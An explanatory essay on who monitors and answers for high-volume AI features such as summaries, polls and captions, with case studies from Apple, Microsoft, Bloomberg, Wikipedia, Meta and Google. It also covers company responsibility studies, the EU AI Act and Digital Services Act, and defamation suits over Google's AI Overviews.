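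Apple has since replaced the model. In Apple's tests, human graders preferred the new three-billion-parameter version on 45.6% of prompts and the old one on 23.3%. They assessed qualities such as truthfulness and how well the model followed instructions. Apple says it works to avoid perpetuating stereotypes, but these scores don't measure stereotyping. Someone would have to repeat the AI Forensics tests to find out whether the bias has shrunk.

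### When outputs never leave the phone

Pinterest can draw a weighted sample because it logs what people view. Apple has no equivalent log of its summaries and never receives them, so it can't sample them, whatever the law may require. The phone generates them from private messages and emails, and Apple says it doesn't collect that content. Users can export a report of their Apple Intelligence requests, but according to Apple's privacy terms, it covers requests that leave the device.

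People affected by a bad summary are also poorly placed to report it. The sender of a message doesn't see the summary, and the recipient sees only the summary unless they open the message. Apple suspended its news summaries in 2025 after publishers complained. The publishers could compare the summaries with their own articles in public, which nobody can do for a private conversation.

Apple has described a partial substitute for reading users' emails. Staff have a language model write many invented emails on a range of topics. Apple sends embeddings of these to some of the devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest match. It sends back a deliberately noisy answer, and Apple adds up the answers to learn which invented emails are most like real ones. Staff can test summaries on those without reading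 anyone's mail.

The noise protects privacy by hiding anything rare. In a simplified version, each of a million phones answers a yes-or-no question truthfully half the time and otherwise picks an answer at random. If the true answer is "no" everywhere, about 250,000 phones will still say "yes", give or take about 430. If it is "yes" on ten phones, the expected total rises by only five:

10 phones × 50% = 5 extra "yes" answers

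No one could detect that. Apple uses a similar method for the prompts people type to create custom emoji, and says a term becomes discoverable only after hundreds of people have used it.

Testers can therefore use the invented emails as stand-ins for common inputs and measure how often the model makes ordinary mistakes. The method is designed not to find the strange messages that trigger rare failures, so testers have to think of those themselves, as AI Forensics did with its ambiguous pronouns.

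A judge model on each phone could also compare one random summary with its source and send back only a noisy "pass" or "fail". With a million phones and the same amount of noise, the estimated failure rate would be accurate to about 0.2 percentage points, not counting the judge's own errors. That would be enough to measure a failure rate of 16%, but not one of 1 in 100,000.

Voluntary reports are the best source for rare failures. If a user agrees to send both the original message and its summary, developers can reproduce the failure, write similar tests and check whether an update fixes it. But people may be least willing to share their most private messages, so developers may never learn about some kinds of failure.

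Wayfair has a large advantage over an outside auditor because it can read any summary it has published. Apple's advantage is smaller. It has the exact version of the model behind each feature and a rough idea of what people's emails are about, but to see what the model writes, it mostly has to test it on made-up messages, as AI Forensics did.

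## Who answers for a feature inside a company

Finding a failure helps only if someone has the duty and the power to act on it. The Lilie James poll stayed up for four days, perhaps because nobody at Microsoft had the job of reading the comments under it, or because the people who read them couldn't remove it.

### Five groups and one poll

Several groups usually help produce a single artifact. Microsoft hasn't said who built its polls, but a large company might divide the work like this.

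A model team trains a language model or buys access to one. The team tests the model's general abilities and its response to dangerous requests, such as for help making weapons. It doesn't know that another team will use the model to write polls, so the other team has to test that use.

The team that writes the prompt tries it on a few dozen articles, probably about sports, politics and films, and the polls look fine. Another team will decide which articles get a poll, so the prompt writers don't ask which articles shouldn't have one.

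The product team that runs the page receives each poll as text to display. It checks that the text fits its box and that votes register. The poll came from colleagues who specialize in AI, so the team assumes they have checked the content.

Trust and safety staff, who deal with abuse on the site, mostly moderate what users post, so a poll written by the company's own software may never enter their queue. When readers complain, a moderator may be able to delete a rude comment but not the poll that provoked it.

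The Guardian knew the story better than any of these teams and would have seen the problem in seconds. But a partner sees the finished page only when readers do and has no controls over the feature.

On paper, this looks like a lot of checking. If each of the four internal teams independently caught half of all bad polls, together they would catch nearly all of them:

1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 94%

But none of the four teams checks whether a poll belongs beside the article, so their chance of catching the Lilie James poll is close to zero. Adding a fifth team to check something else, such as spelling, wouldn't raise it.

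The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person contributed, and by whether ignorance or pressure was a good excuse. He rejected the common answer of blaming the person at the top, because leaders often accept responsibility for things they had no part in and then carry on as before. He also rejected blaming the whole organization, another common answer, because then no one in particular has to change anything.

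Ignorance would be a weak excuse, because any of the internal teams could have read 50 polls on articles about deaths in under 20 minutes. But Thompson's approach assigns blame after something has gone wrong, and a company also has to decide beforehand whose job it is to read those polls.

### Microsoft's editors and the Guardian's letter

Contractors on Microsoft's news site once rewrote headlines, chose better photographs, planned content and kept the editorial calendars of partner websites, according to The Chronicle's *Microsoft is cutting dozens of MSN news production workers*. Many of them belonged to a division that also ran search, advertising and the Edge browser, as IPS News' *Microsoft lays off journalists to replace them with AI* (2020) reports.

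In 2020 Microsoft ended the contracts of about 50 journalists who maintained MSN's news pages in the United States and 27 in the United Kingdom, according to Engadget's *Microsoft cuts dozens of staff as it shifts to AI*. DIGIT reports that one worker worried that software would not know the site's strict editorial guidelines and might let inappropriate stories through.

Six weeks later the company also cut dozens of full-time staff, many of them senior. Government Technology's *Microsoft Moves Away from Human Editors, Shifts to AI* quotes a former employee as saying that a few people still watched the home page, but mainly to prevent gaffes. The software had already illustrated a singer's reflections on racism with a photograph of one of the singer's bandmates.

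The cuts removed many of the people most likely to look at a story together with what appeared around it, and Microsoft hasn't said who took over that work. This doesn't prove that an editor would have stopped the poll three years later. Microsoft wouldn't tell O'Sullivan and Gordon how many editors it still had, and it said human reviewers had approved the Ottawa guide with the food bank in it.

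The Guardian had also asked Microsoft to keep experimental generative AI away from its journalism. Anna Bateson, the chief executive of the Guardian Media Group, wrote to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the poll was exactly what the newspaper had feared and that this fear was "a key reason" for the request, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023).

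So people at Microsoft had received the request before the poll appeared. They may not have passed it on to whoever ran the polls, or someone may have received it and decided to go ahead. In either case, a licensing manager who gets such a request can't fulfil it alone, because another team controls the page.

Bateson asked Microsoft to add a note taking full responsibility for the poll, not to use such technology on or beside Guardian articles without the newspaper's explicit approval, and always to tell readers when generative AI had created something next to a news publisher's work. Neowin's *The Guardian battles controversy over offensive AI-backed poll, blames Microsoft for it* prints the last two requests in full. Bateson also complained that Microsoft had not given a substantive answer about paying publishers for the use of their work in AI.

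A Microsoft spokesperson said that "a poll should not have appeared alongside an article of this nature" and that the company was investigating the cause and had switched off its polls on all news articles. Neither Axios nor CNN reports that Microsoft agreed to the note or to asking for approval in future. Switching off every poll was a strong response that protected other publishers too. It also meant that Microsoft did not have to say who should have kept this poll off the page.

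Even the cleanup seems to have involved more than one party. Ars Technica's *Inserted AI-generated Microsoft poll about woman’s death rankles The Guardian* (2023) notes that critical comments stayed visible for a time after the poll was gone, so new readers would have seen people attacking the Guardian's journalists over a poll they could not see.

### Bloomberg and Wikipedia

Bloomberg, a financial news company, began putting AI-written summaries at the top of its articles in early 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a New York Times report quoted in Siegler's *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem*. One summary gave the wrong date for a tariff announcement, although the article had it right. Bloomberg said that 99% of the summaries met its standards and that its journalists had full control over whether a summary appeared, before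 and after publication.

This arrangement gives full control to the right person. The journalist who wrote the article can recognize a bad summary without looking anything up, and can remove it if a reader complains. But Bloomberg did not say in its statement that journalists must read each summary before it appears, and a busy reporter may not.

Its own figures suggest that corrections catch only some of the failures. Bloomberg publishes thousands of articles a day. Suppose that only 1,000 of them had a summary, over 70 days:

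1,000 × 70 days × 1% = 700 summaries below standard

36 corrections ÷ 700 ≈ 5%

Journalists may have removed many of the other summaries without a correction, and some may have been dull or badly phrased rather than false. Or perhaps nobody noticed them. Siegler argues that Bloomberg should not have given the summaries such prominence if even 1% of them fail.

Still, three dozen public corrections are partly a sign of good oversight. A company that issues no corrections may have a lower failure rate, or it may have no one responsible for finding errors. Comparing companies by their number of corrections would therefore penalize the ones that check.

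Wikipedia's volunteer editors stopped a trial of AI summaries before it had properly begun. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, had planned to show short summaries above some articles on phones for two weeks. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia Pulls Plug on AI Summaries After Editors Revolt* (2025) reports that readers would have had to opt in and that each summary carried a yellow "unverified" label. The editors objected strongly, and one predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation". The Foundation paused the rollout a day after announcing it and promised not to add such summaries without involving editors.

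Far more people work on Wikipedia than on Microsoft's news site, so the number of people involved can't be the whole problem. The Wikimedia Foundation announced its plan where the people responsible for the articles could discuss it, and backed down when they rejected it. The Guardian also raised much the same objection with Microsoft in advance, but it had no comparable influence over the page.

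A veto also has drawbacks. The Foundation wanted to help readers who find technical articles hard to follow, and those readers had little say in the decision. The editors rejected the summaries without a measured failure rate, which the trial might have helped to supply. Wikipedia may have lost something useful, but the Foundation stopped the trial too early to tell.

### What studies of companies have found

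Product managers decide what a team builds and when it launches, so they seem the natural people to answer for a small feature. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 25 of them and a survey of 303 people in product roles. Those interviewed saw themselves more as guardrails, upholding standards set by people above them, than as the gatekeepers described in earlier studies, who decide whether something ships.

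Some assumed that another team had already dealt with the risks. One, given the pseudonym Peter, described the number of teams and the bureaucracy involved before a launch, then said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". The researchers found this attitude mostly at larger, more specialized companies, which are also the most likely to publish millions of artifacts.

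In the survey, 77% said a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like was a challenge for them or their team. Only 17% said they were unclear about expectations or how the matter related to their role. People may therefore know they have some responsibility without knowing what to do about it.

| Practice | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Asking about a model's data or limitations | 38.3% |
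| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing, or deliberately trying to make the system fail | 14.2% |
| None | 19.8% |

The practices that would have exposed the Lilie James poll rank near the bottom. One interviewee said that promotions depend on shipping products, so an employee who delays a launch to test a product may hurt their own chances of promotion.

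People whose companies had a policy on generative AI were much more likely to report adversarial testing. The study's abstract says that organizational conditions made some practices up to 14 times more likely, but the figure behind this, 14.44, is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability. Suppose that 5% of people without a policy do adversarial testing:

odds without a policy: 5 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.053

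odds with a policy: 0.053 × 14.44 ≈ 0.76

probability with a policy: 0.76 ÷ 1.76 ≈ 43%

That is between eight and nine times as likely, not 14 times. The difference is still large, but the estimate is imprecise because only about 43 respondents had done any adversarial testing. Companies that write policies may also differ in other ways, such as having more money for testing. Respondents qualified by either using generative AI at work or putting it into products, so many may never have launched a feature like the polls.

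A broader review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for optimism. It covers 161 studies of people who build AI at companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, responsible AI work usually depended on a few motivated individuals, and some employees were told to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, rather than look for problems. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialized jobs and routine tests. Some teams now keep internal databases of failures that users report.

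But the review also found that companies often leave it unclear who should maintain the documentation, and that employees struggle to update it when models change quickly. Records of who owns a feature have the same two problems.

Most of this evidence is what employees say about their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three observed people at work through contextual inquiry and two were controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States, and nine studies included any from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but are not fully independent of it.

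Surveys of auditors and security staff show similar confusion at the top. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 people in 2026. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* reports who they thought would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The board or executives | 28% |
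| The chief information or technology officer | 18% |
| The chief information security officer | 13% |
| Don't know | 20% |

Any of these answers could be right, since companies can organize themselves differently. But a board can't read the AI-generated polls itself, and naming a senior officer as responsible doesn't establish who reads them.

Having a governance program doesn't establish who answers for a feature either. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that 77% of organizations were working on AI governance. In the same report, 49% of participants said that people in their organization didn't understand its governance obligations (Treasury & Risk, 2025).

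### What the remedies cost

The usual advice is to name an owner. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that major regulations and standards typically make the organizations that develop, provide or deploy a system mainly responsible for monitoring. Nobody doubted that Microsoft was responsible for the polls, but a company also has to choose a person inside it to be responsible for the feature.

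*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends a named business owner for each "material" AI system and clarity about who approves its launch and any major change. The word "material" could exempt many features that attract little attention. Before the poll about Lilie James, a manager asked to list Microsoft's material AI systems might well have left out the polls.

A company therefore needs an inventory that includes small features. Suppose that it has 300 of them and that describing each takes four hours:

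300 × 4 hours = 1,200 hours

That is about 30 weeks of one person's work, and the list starts going out of date immediately. Teams asked to report their own features will miss the ones they have forgotten. Keeping the list complete takes less work if the company blocks any software from using a model until someone has entered the feature and its owner. Engineers will find this irritating, especially for small experiments.

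Each owner then needs time to do the job. If every owner spent five hours a week reading outputs and complaints, roughly what Netflix's raters need for their weekly sample, the company would need about 38 full-time people:

300 × 5 hours ÷ 40 hours ≈ 38 people

This costs money, but far less than reading every output of even one large feature. The company could also spend less time on harmless features and more on those that deal with news, health or private individuals.

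A feature can lose its owner when people change jobs or the company reorganizes. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes a checklist item called "No gaps", which calls for companies to keep responsibility assigned through updates, handovers and reorganizations. The checklist also calls for a procedure to resolve disputes over who is responsible. When a feature's owner leaves, the company should ask who will take over, just as it would for a budget.

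An owner whose promotion depends on a feature's popularity also has a reason not to look for its failures. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends managing testing separately from development. This costs more and adds a handover, so either the testers need the right to delay a launch or the owner needs to be required to respond to their findings.

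A staged release limits the damage while people are still learning how a feature fails. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 polls is atrocious, that the site would normally publish 10 million a day, and that it starts with 1% of articles for a week:

10,000,000 × 1% × 7 days ÷ 100,000 = 7 atrocious polls

A full release would have published 700 in the same week instead of seven. If each of the seven gets 1,000 views and one viewer in 1,000 complains, the chance of at least one complaint is 99.9%. The company delays the full release by a week and loses some advertising. But the week is wasted if the team looks only at votes and clicks, or if nobody reads the complaint.

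A rule that keeps AI features off a partner's articles is much easier to enforce than one that keeps them off certain topics. Software has to recognize a topic, and it will miss some articles and wrongly exclude others. Microsoft knew which articles came from the Guardian, so a rule against AI features beside them would have covered every one without any judgment about content. Microsoft would have lost whatever the polls earned on those pages. Someone with control of the page only had to receive the Guardian's request and act on it.

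An off switch matters because a slow response lets failures accumulate. At 100 tail failures a day, a feature that takes four days to stop publishes 400 more, and one that takes an hour publishes about four. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. The question covered only security incidents, but a company that can't stop a system after one probably can't stop a feature that is publishing bad captions either.

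Owners can test whether they can switch a feature off by doing so for a few minutes on a quiet day. They may find that the page breaks without the text, that old outputs remain in storage, or that the only engineer with permission is on holiday. Switching a feature off can't recall emails already sent, so features like Mercari's need more checking beforehand.

Expiry dates shut down features that everyone has forgotten. A feature turns itself off after a year, say, unless its owner renews it and shows a recent sample of its outputs. At two hours each, 300 renewals take 600 hours a year. Some useful features will disappear by accident, and some owners will renew without reading anything. But if the owner has left and nobody has taken over, the feature stops, whereas now it would keep publishing.

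These costs are guesses, and there is little direct evidence of how many failures each remedy prevents. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed were controlled experiments, so companies mostly have to rely on reasoning like this. The inventory and the named owner should probably come first, because without them no one will use the switch or decide on a renewal.

### Fast withdrawal in the summer of 2026

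Some companies seem to rely on releasing a feature and withdrawing it if people object. In *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, Stan (2026) describes two examples from the summer of 2026.

Meta launched an image generator called Muse Image on July 7, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). It could use photos from any public Instagram account as a reference unless the owner had opted out. Users warned one another about the setting, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to change it. Meta removed the feature that Friday, Veiga reports in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026), and said it had "missed the mark".

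On July 30, Google added a button to Google Earth that let people generate images based on its satellite and aerial pictures. The tool infuriated researchers who use Google Earth to check whether other images are real. The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) reports that the news agency AFP used it to fabricate an explosion in Paris and a bomb crater in Russia. Google first pointed out that the images contained invisible watermarks and that its policies forbade misleading use. The next day, July 31, it withdrew the tool while it worked on stronger safeguards.

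Both withdrawals were quick and probably prevented a good deal of harm. Other features stayed up much longer after people had noticed a problem:

| Feature | Time before the company withdrew or narrowed it |
|---|---|
| Google Earth's image tool | 1 day after launch |
| Meta's use of Instagram photographs | 3 days after launch |
| Microsoft's poll on Lilie James | 4 days after it appeared |
| Apple's news summaries | about a month after the false Mangione summary |
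| TikTok's video descriptions | about four months after the first posts about them |

Five cases can't establish a rule, but the difference makes sense. Google and Meta announced their tools, so critics tried them at once, and the objections came from large groups who understood what was wrong. A small feature like captioning gets no announcement, and its failures appear one at a time, often to people who don't recognize them as errors.

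In the two quick cases, where withdrawal worked best, a short review before release would also have made it unnecessary. The faults were in the design and didn't depend on a rare output. A tester at Google could have asked for a fake explosion in Paris and got one, as AFP did. A reviewer at Meta could have read a description of the feature and asked whether people would want strangers to use their photographs this way.

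Withdrawing a feature matters most for rare failures, because no affordable review will find them all before launch. But withdrawal can't undo harm already done. People had shared screenshots of Google's fake satellite images before the button disappeared, and those images can keep circulating. A company that skips the review also leaves the testing to the public. Instagram users had to learn about a setting and change it to protect themselves from a feature that lasted less than a week.

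### Google's advice to check everything by hand

On October 1, 2026, Google updated its advice to website owners who use generative AI to say that it is "critical to manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publication. *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the advice also covers page titles, the short descriptions shown in search results, structured data (labels that software reads) and alt text (image descriptions that software reads aloud to blind people).

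Google's advice to website owners is unusually thorough for content that attracts so little attention. Google told them that models predict likely words and don't retrieve facts. *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google said it updated the advice to match what its staff already say at developer events. Google announced no change to how it ranks pages, so a site that ignores the advice may face no direct penalty.

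A small site can follow it. A shop with 10,000 product photographs would need about 56 hours to look at each description for 20 seconds, and it would only have to do so once. Google could not do the same for its AI Overviews. It doesn't publish how many it generates, but suppose that they appear on 13.7% of its 5 trillion searches a year, the share that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches:

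5 trillion × 13.7% ÷ 365 ≈ 1.88 billion overviews a day

1.88 billion × 20 seconds ≈ 10.4 million hours

10.4 million hours ÷ 8 hours per shift ≈ 1.3 million people

Google may show the same stored overview to many people. If each overview served 100 searches, reading them all would still take about 13,000 people.

Looking things up reduces a model's errors but doesn't eliminate them. Google could argue that its overviews are different because they draw on web pages found at the time of the search, and Rijo agrees that the warning about predicting words fits a model working alone better than it fits Google's search products. But Rijo also cites a Stanford study of legal research tools that retrieve documents, in which 17% to 33% of answers contained hallucinations.

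A better defense is that nobody could instantly answer billions of searches if a person had to read each answer first. That is true, but it is a reason for sampling, staged releases and named owners. It also applies equally to a large shop that generates a million product descriptions, and Google's advice makes no exception for such a shop.

Under the advice, whoever publishes text on an ordinary website is responsible for it and should have checked it. The advice doesn't help publishers with the headlines that Google Discover rewrites, because they can't review those before readers see them.

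## What the law asks of features classed as low risk

Google's advice to check everything by hand has no legal force. The European Union's AI Act does, and it demands far less of a company that publishes captions, polls or summaries. The Act sorts AI systems mainly by purpose, into the four categories that gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) lists:

| Category | Example | Main requirement |
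|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | An app for making fake nude images of real people | Ban |
| High risk | Software that screens job applicants | Testing, logging and human oversight |
| Limited risk | A chatbot or a tool that writes summaries | Disclosure that AI is involved |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | Almost nothing |

A system is usually high risk if it works in a listed field, such as employment, education, migration or access to essential services, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine. Captions and polls normally meet neither condition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also clarifies that a component isn't a safety component if it serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance.

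A company whose system is in a listed field can still conclude that the system poses no significant risk, but it has to document that assessment and register the system. Companies that publish AI-generated polls don't have to document why they consider them harmless.

Sorting features by purpose is practical because a company can work out its duties before it publishes anything. But the category doesn't depend on how many items a feature publishes or how many of them fail. Microsoft's poll feature would have been in the same category whether its polls appeared beside a football report or the article about Lilie James.

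### The dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Start | Duty |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Visible labels on certain content, and machine-readable marks on the output of new generative systems |
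| December 2, 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems that were on the market before August 2 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for systems in the listed fields |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for systems in regulated products |

The grace period for older systems covers only the machine-readable marks (ComplianceHub.Wiki). Companies don't have to label what they published before August, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Companies that break the transparency rules can be fined up to 3% of their turnover (PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*).

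### Which artifacts need a mark or a label

The company that provides a generative system has to mark its output in a form that software can detect, for example with a watermark. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026), this duty covers summaries but not image captions or recommendation systems that only rank existing items. This is the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

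Transcripts of conversations are also exempt, on the grounds that they don't change the meaning of what people said. But a transcript does change the meaning when Whisper fills a silence with words nobody spoke.

Fewer artifacts need a label that readers can see. The organization that uses the system must provide this label, and for text the duty covers only what the organization publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission's examples of covered text include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. The duty does not cover ordinary product descriptions or a news summary that a chatbot generates for one user. It probably doesn't cover Apple's notification summaries either, since each phone generates them for a single reader.

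Short texts that don't materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts are also outside it. A poll asking readers to guess why a woman died arguably communicates none of these, so the Microsoft poll might not need a visible label even today.

A publisher can leave the label off if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission sets a high standard for this review. Someone with relevant knowledge has to examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or an automated review isn't enough, so Netflix's judge model wouldn't qualify. At ten minutes an artifact and $15 an hour, reviewing 10 million artifacts would cost $25 million a day:

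10,000,000 × $2.50 = $25,000,000

A label costs almost nothing, so nearly every company with a large feature will choose to add one. The Commission also wants publishers that use the exception for reviewed text to make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. This is close to naming a feature owner, but a company that labels unreviewed text doesn't have to name anyone.

### What a label does about accuracy

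Labelling AI-generated content doesn't directly make it more accurate. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that these rules require transparency about AI but don't restrict what companies use it for. Whether a summary complies depends on whether it has any required label, not on whether it is accurate, so a clearly labelled false summary complies.

Labels might still make readers more careful, but readers blamed the Guardian for the Microsoft poll despite its label. A label under the Act could cause the same confusion, because it has to disclose only that AI produced the text, not whose AI it was.

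The rules on placement are more useful. A label hidden under layers of menus doesn't count as clear, so the label that Google Discover hid behind "See more" would probably fail for headlines on public matters.

Marks could also help outside auditors find AI-written text that a site hasn't labeled, because providers must offer a way to detect the marks. But providers only have to do what is technically feasible, and a four-word headline leaves little room for a watermark.

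### Apple's model and systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If such a model poses "systemic risk", its developer has to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Decoder reports that AI Forensics, which found ethnic and gender bias in Apple's on-device model, argues that the model is general-purpose and might pose systemic risk because of its reach. If it does, Apple would have to do much more testing, even though no single summary looks dangerous.

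This argument has some merit. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, according to EY (2025), and the Act's criteria for designation include the number of users. Apple's summaries run on hundreds of millions of devices.

But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) puts the on-device model at about 3 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so a model of that size would reach the threshold only after an enormous amount of text:

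10^25 ÷ (6 × 3,000,000,000) ≈ 560 trillion tokens

Meta trained its Llama 3 models, some of them far larger than Apple's, on about 15 trillion tokens. The calculation leaves out any use of bigger models to train Apple's, but the gap is very wide. If the Commission designated the model, Apple could answer that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general-purpose AI model providers* says developers may make this argument. Apple seems to have the stronger case under the Act's current wording.

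Apple may have less time to comply with the ordinary rules for general-purpose models than AI Forensics assumed. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 comply, but Apple has since released a new generation of models. If regulators treat these as new models, the extra time doesn't apply to them. Massa, Grech and Scicluna note that the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

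### What very large platforms have to assess

The number of users matters more under the Digital Services Act, another EU law. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. Every year these companies have to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights. They also have to take reasonable measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit.

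The assessment includes a service's design and algorithms, so it covers generated features inside these services, such as TikTok's video descriptions and Google's AI Overviews. Under the Omnibus, the assessment and its accompanying measures and audit are the starting point for examining any AI system embedded in a very large platform or search engine.

The law requires platforms to assess risks to society, but it doesn't require them to check samples of their captions or publish an error rate. They have to assess a new feature before launch only if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and hardly anyone would expect captions to have one.

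The iPhone's summaries seem to fall outside this law. Apple's *App Store Risk Assessment Report* (2025) examines risks from the App Store, which is a very large platform. A phone's operating system isn't legally an online platform, because it doesn't store users' content and distribute it to the public.

### Lawsuits over AI summaries

In 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly responsible for false claims in its AI Overviews. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" alongside the names of the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. People who ran those searches got an overview that began "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* explains that the overview had confused the publishers with other companies.

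Search engines have some protection against defamation claims when they only link to other people's pages, as ASIS International notes. A Munich court found that a Google AI Overview went further by combining material from several sources into an answer with a structure that none of them had, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. A search on February 10, after publishers had sent Google a formal warning, still produced much the same text.

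Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the court rejected this argument and ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and pay 80% of the legal costs. The Pew figures support the court's rejection, since users clicked a link inside an AI summary in only about 1% of visits.

The ruling is preliminary, as UTS (2026) points out, and Google said it would appeal.

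A court in the US state of Georgia had earlier accepted a similar defense for a chatbot in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon established that the claim was false. Someone who glances at an overview is less likely to check whether its claims are true.

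Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has perhaps the clearest evidence of financial harm. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed customers canceling contracts. Former customers said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had ever sued Wolf River. The attorney general's case was against other companies, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a January 2026 ruling that Google had tried too late to move Wolf River's suit against it to federal court.

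At last report, two other American suits had not been dismissed either. Mealey's' *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025) covers a man who says an AI overview described him as serving a life sentence for several murders. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) covers false statements by Google's AI about the activist Robby Starbuck.

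| Case | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| Munich publishers | Temporary injunction against Google, which said it would appeal (mid-2026) |
| Wolf River | Google missed the deadline for moving the case to federal court (January 2026) |
| Illinois murder claim | Google's motion to dismiss was pending (November 2025) |
| Starbuck | Google lost its attempt to end the case (July 2026) |

None of these reports describes a court ordering Google to pay damages for a false AI answer.

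### Why liability comes late

Defamation law has no risk categories. Liability depends on whether someone published a false and damaging statement about the claimant and, in the United States, usually on whether the publisher was at fault. A summary can meet that test as easily as a newspaper article can. A label doesn't make an unlawful statement lawful, as the Commission's guidelines make clear.

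But a lawsuit starts only after someone has suffered harm and discovered the cause. Suppose that 1,000 potential customers read a false overview about a company, that 10% go elsewhere because of it, and that 2% of those tell the company why:

1,000 × 10% = 100 lost customers

100 × 2% = 2 who explain

The company loses 98 customers without learning why. Even after it finds out, it has to prove what the overview said, which is hard if the text changes between searches. Ten months after Wolf River sued, the parties were still arguing about which court should hear the case.

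Many failures don't give anyone grounds to sue for defamation. A wrong opening date for a museum doesn't defame anyone, and the bias that AI Forensics found can appear even when each summary is accurate. Lilie James's family couldn't have sued over damage to her reputation, because Australian law doesn't allow defamation claims on behalf of the dead.

Fear of a large claim may still lead companies to check more before launch. They have the most reason to check statements about businesses and public figures, who can afford lawyers, and less reason to check a summary about a private person who may never see it.

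### Severity and volume

There is a good case for leaving small features in a light category. Regulators had to postpone the high-risk rules because they weren't ready even for systems that affect people's jobs and schooling. Suppose that a company with 300 small features had to spend 500 hours on each to meet those rules:

300 × 500 hours = 150,000 hours

That is about 75 people working for a year, some of whom might otherwise be testing software that screens job applicants.

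The weakness of the categories is that they consider how much harm one use of a system might do and largely ignore how many times the system runs. Suppose that hiring software assesses 100,000 people a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them, while a summary feature publishes 10 million artifacts a day and one in 100,000 is seriously wrong:

100,000 × 1% = 1,000 wrongful rejections a year

10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × 365 = 36,500 serious failures a year

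The summaries do more total harm unless their average failure is less than about a thirty-sixth as bad as a wrongful rejection. Many failures probably are that minor, because some bad summaries have hardly any readers. It is also reasonable to give one lost job more weight than dozens of brief humiliations, so total harm alone doesn't determine which system needs stricter rules.

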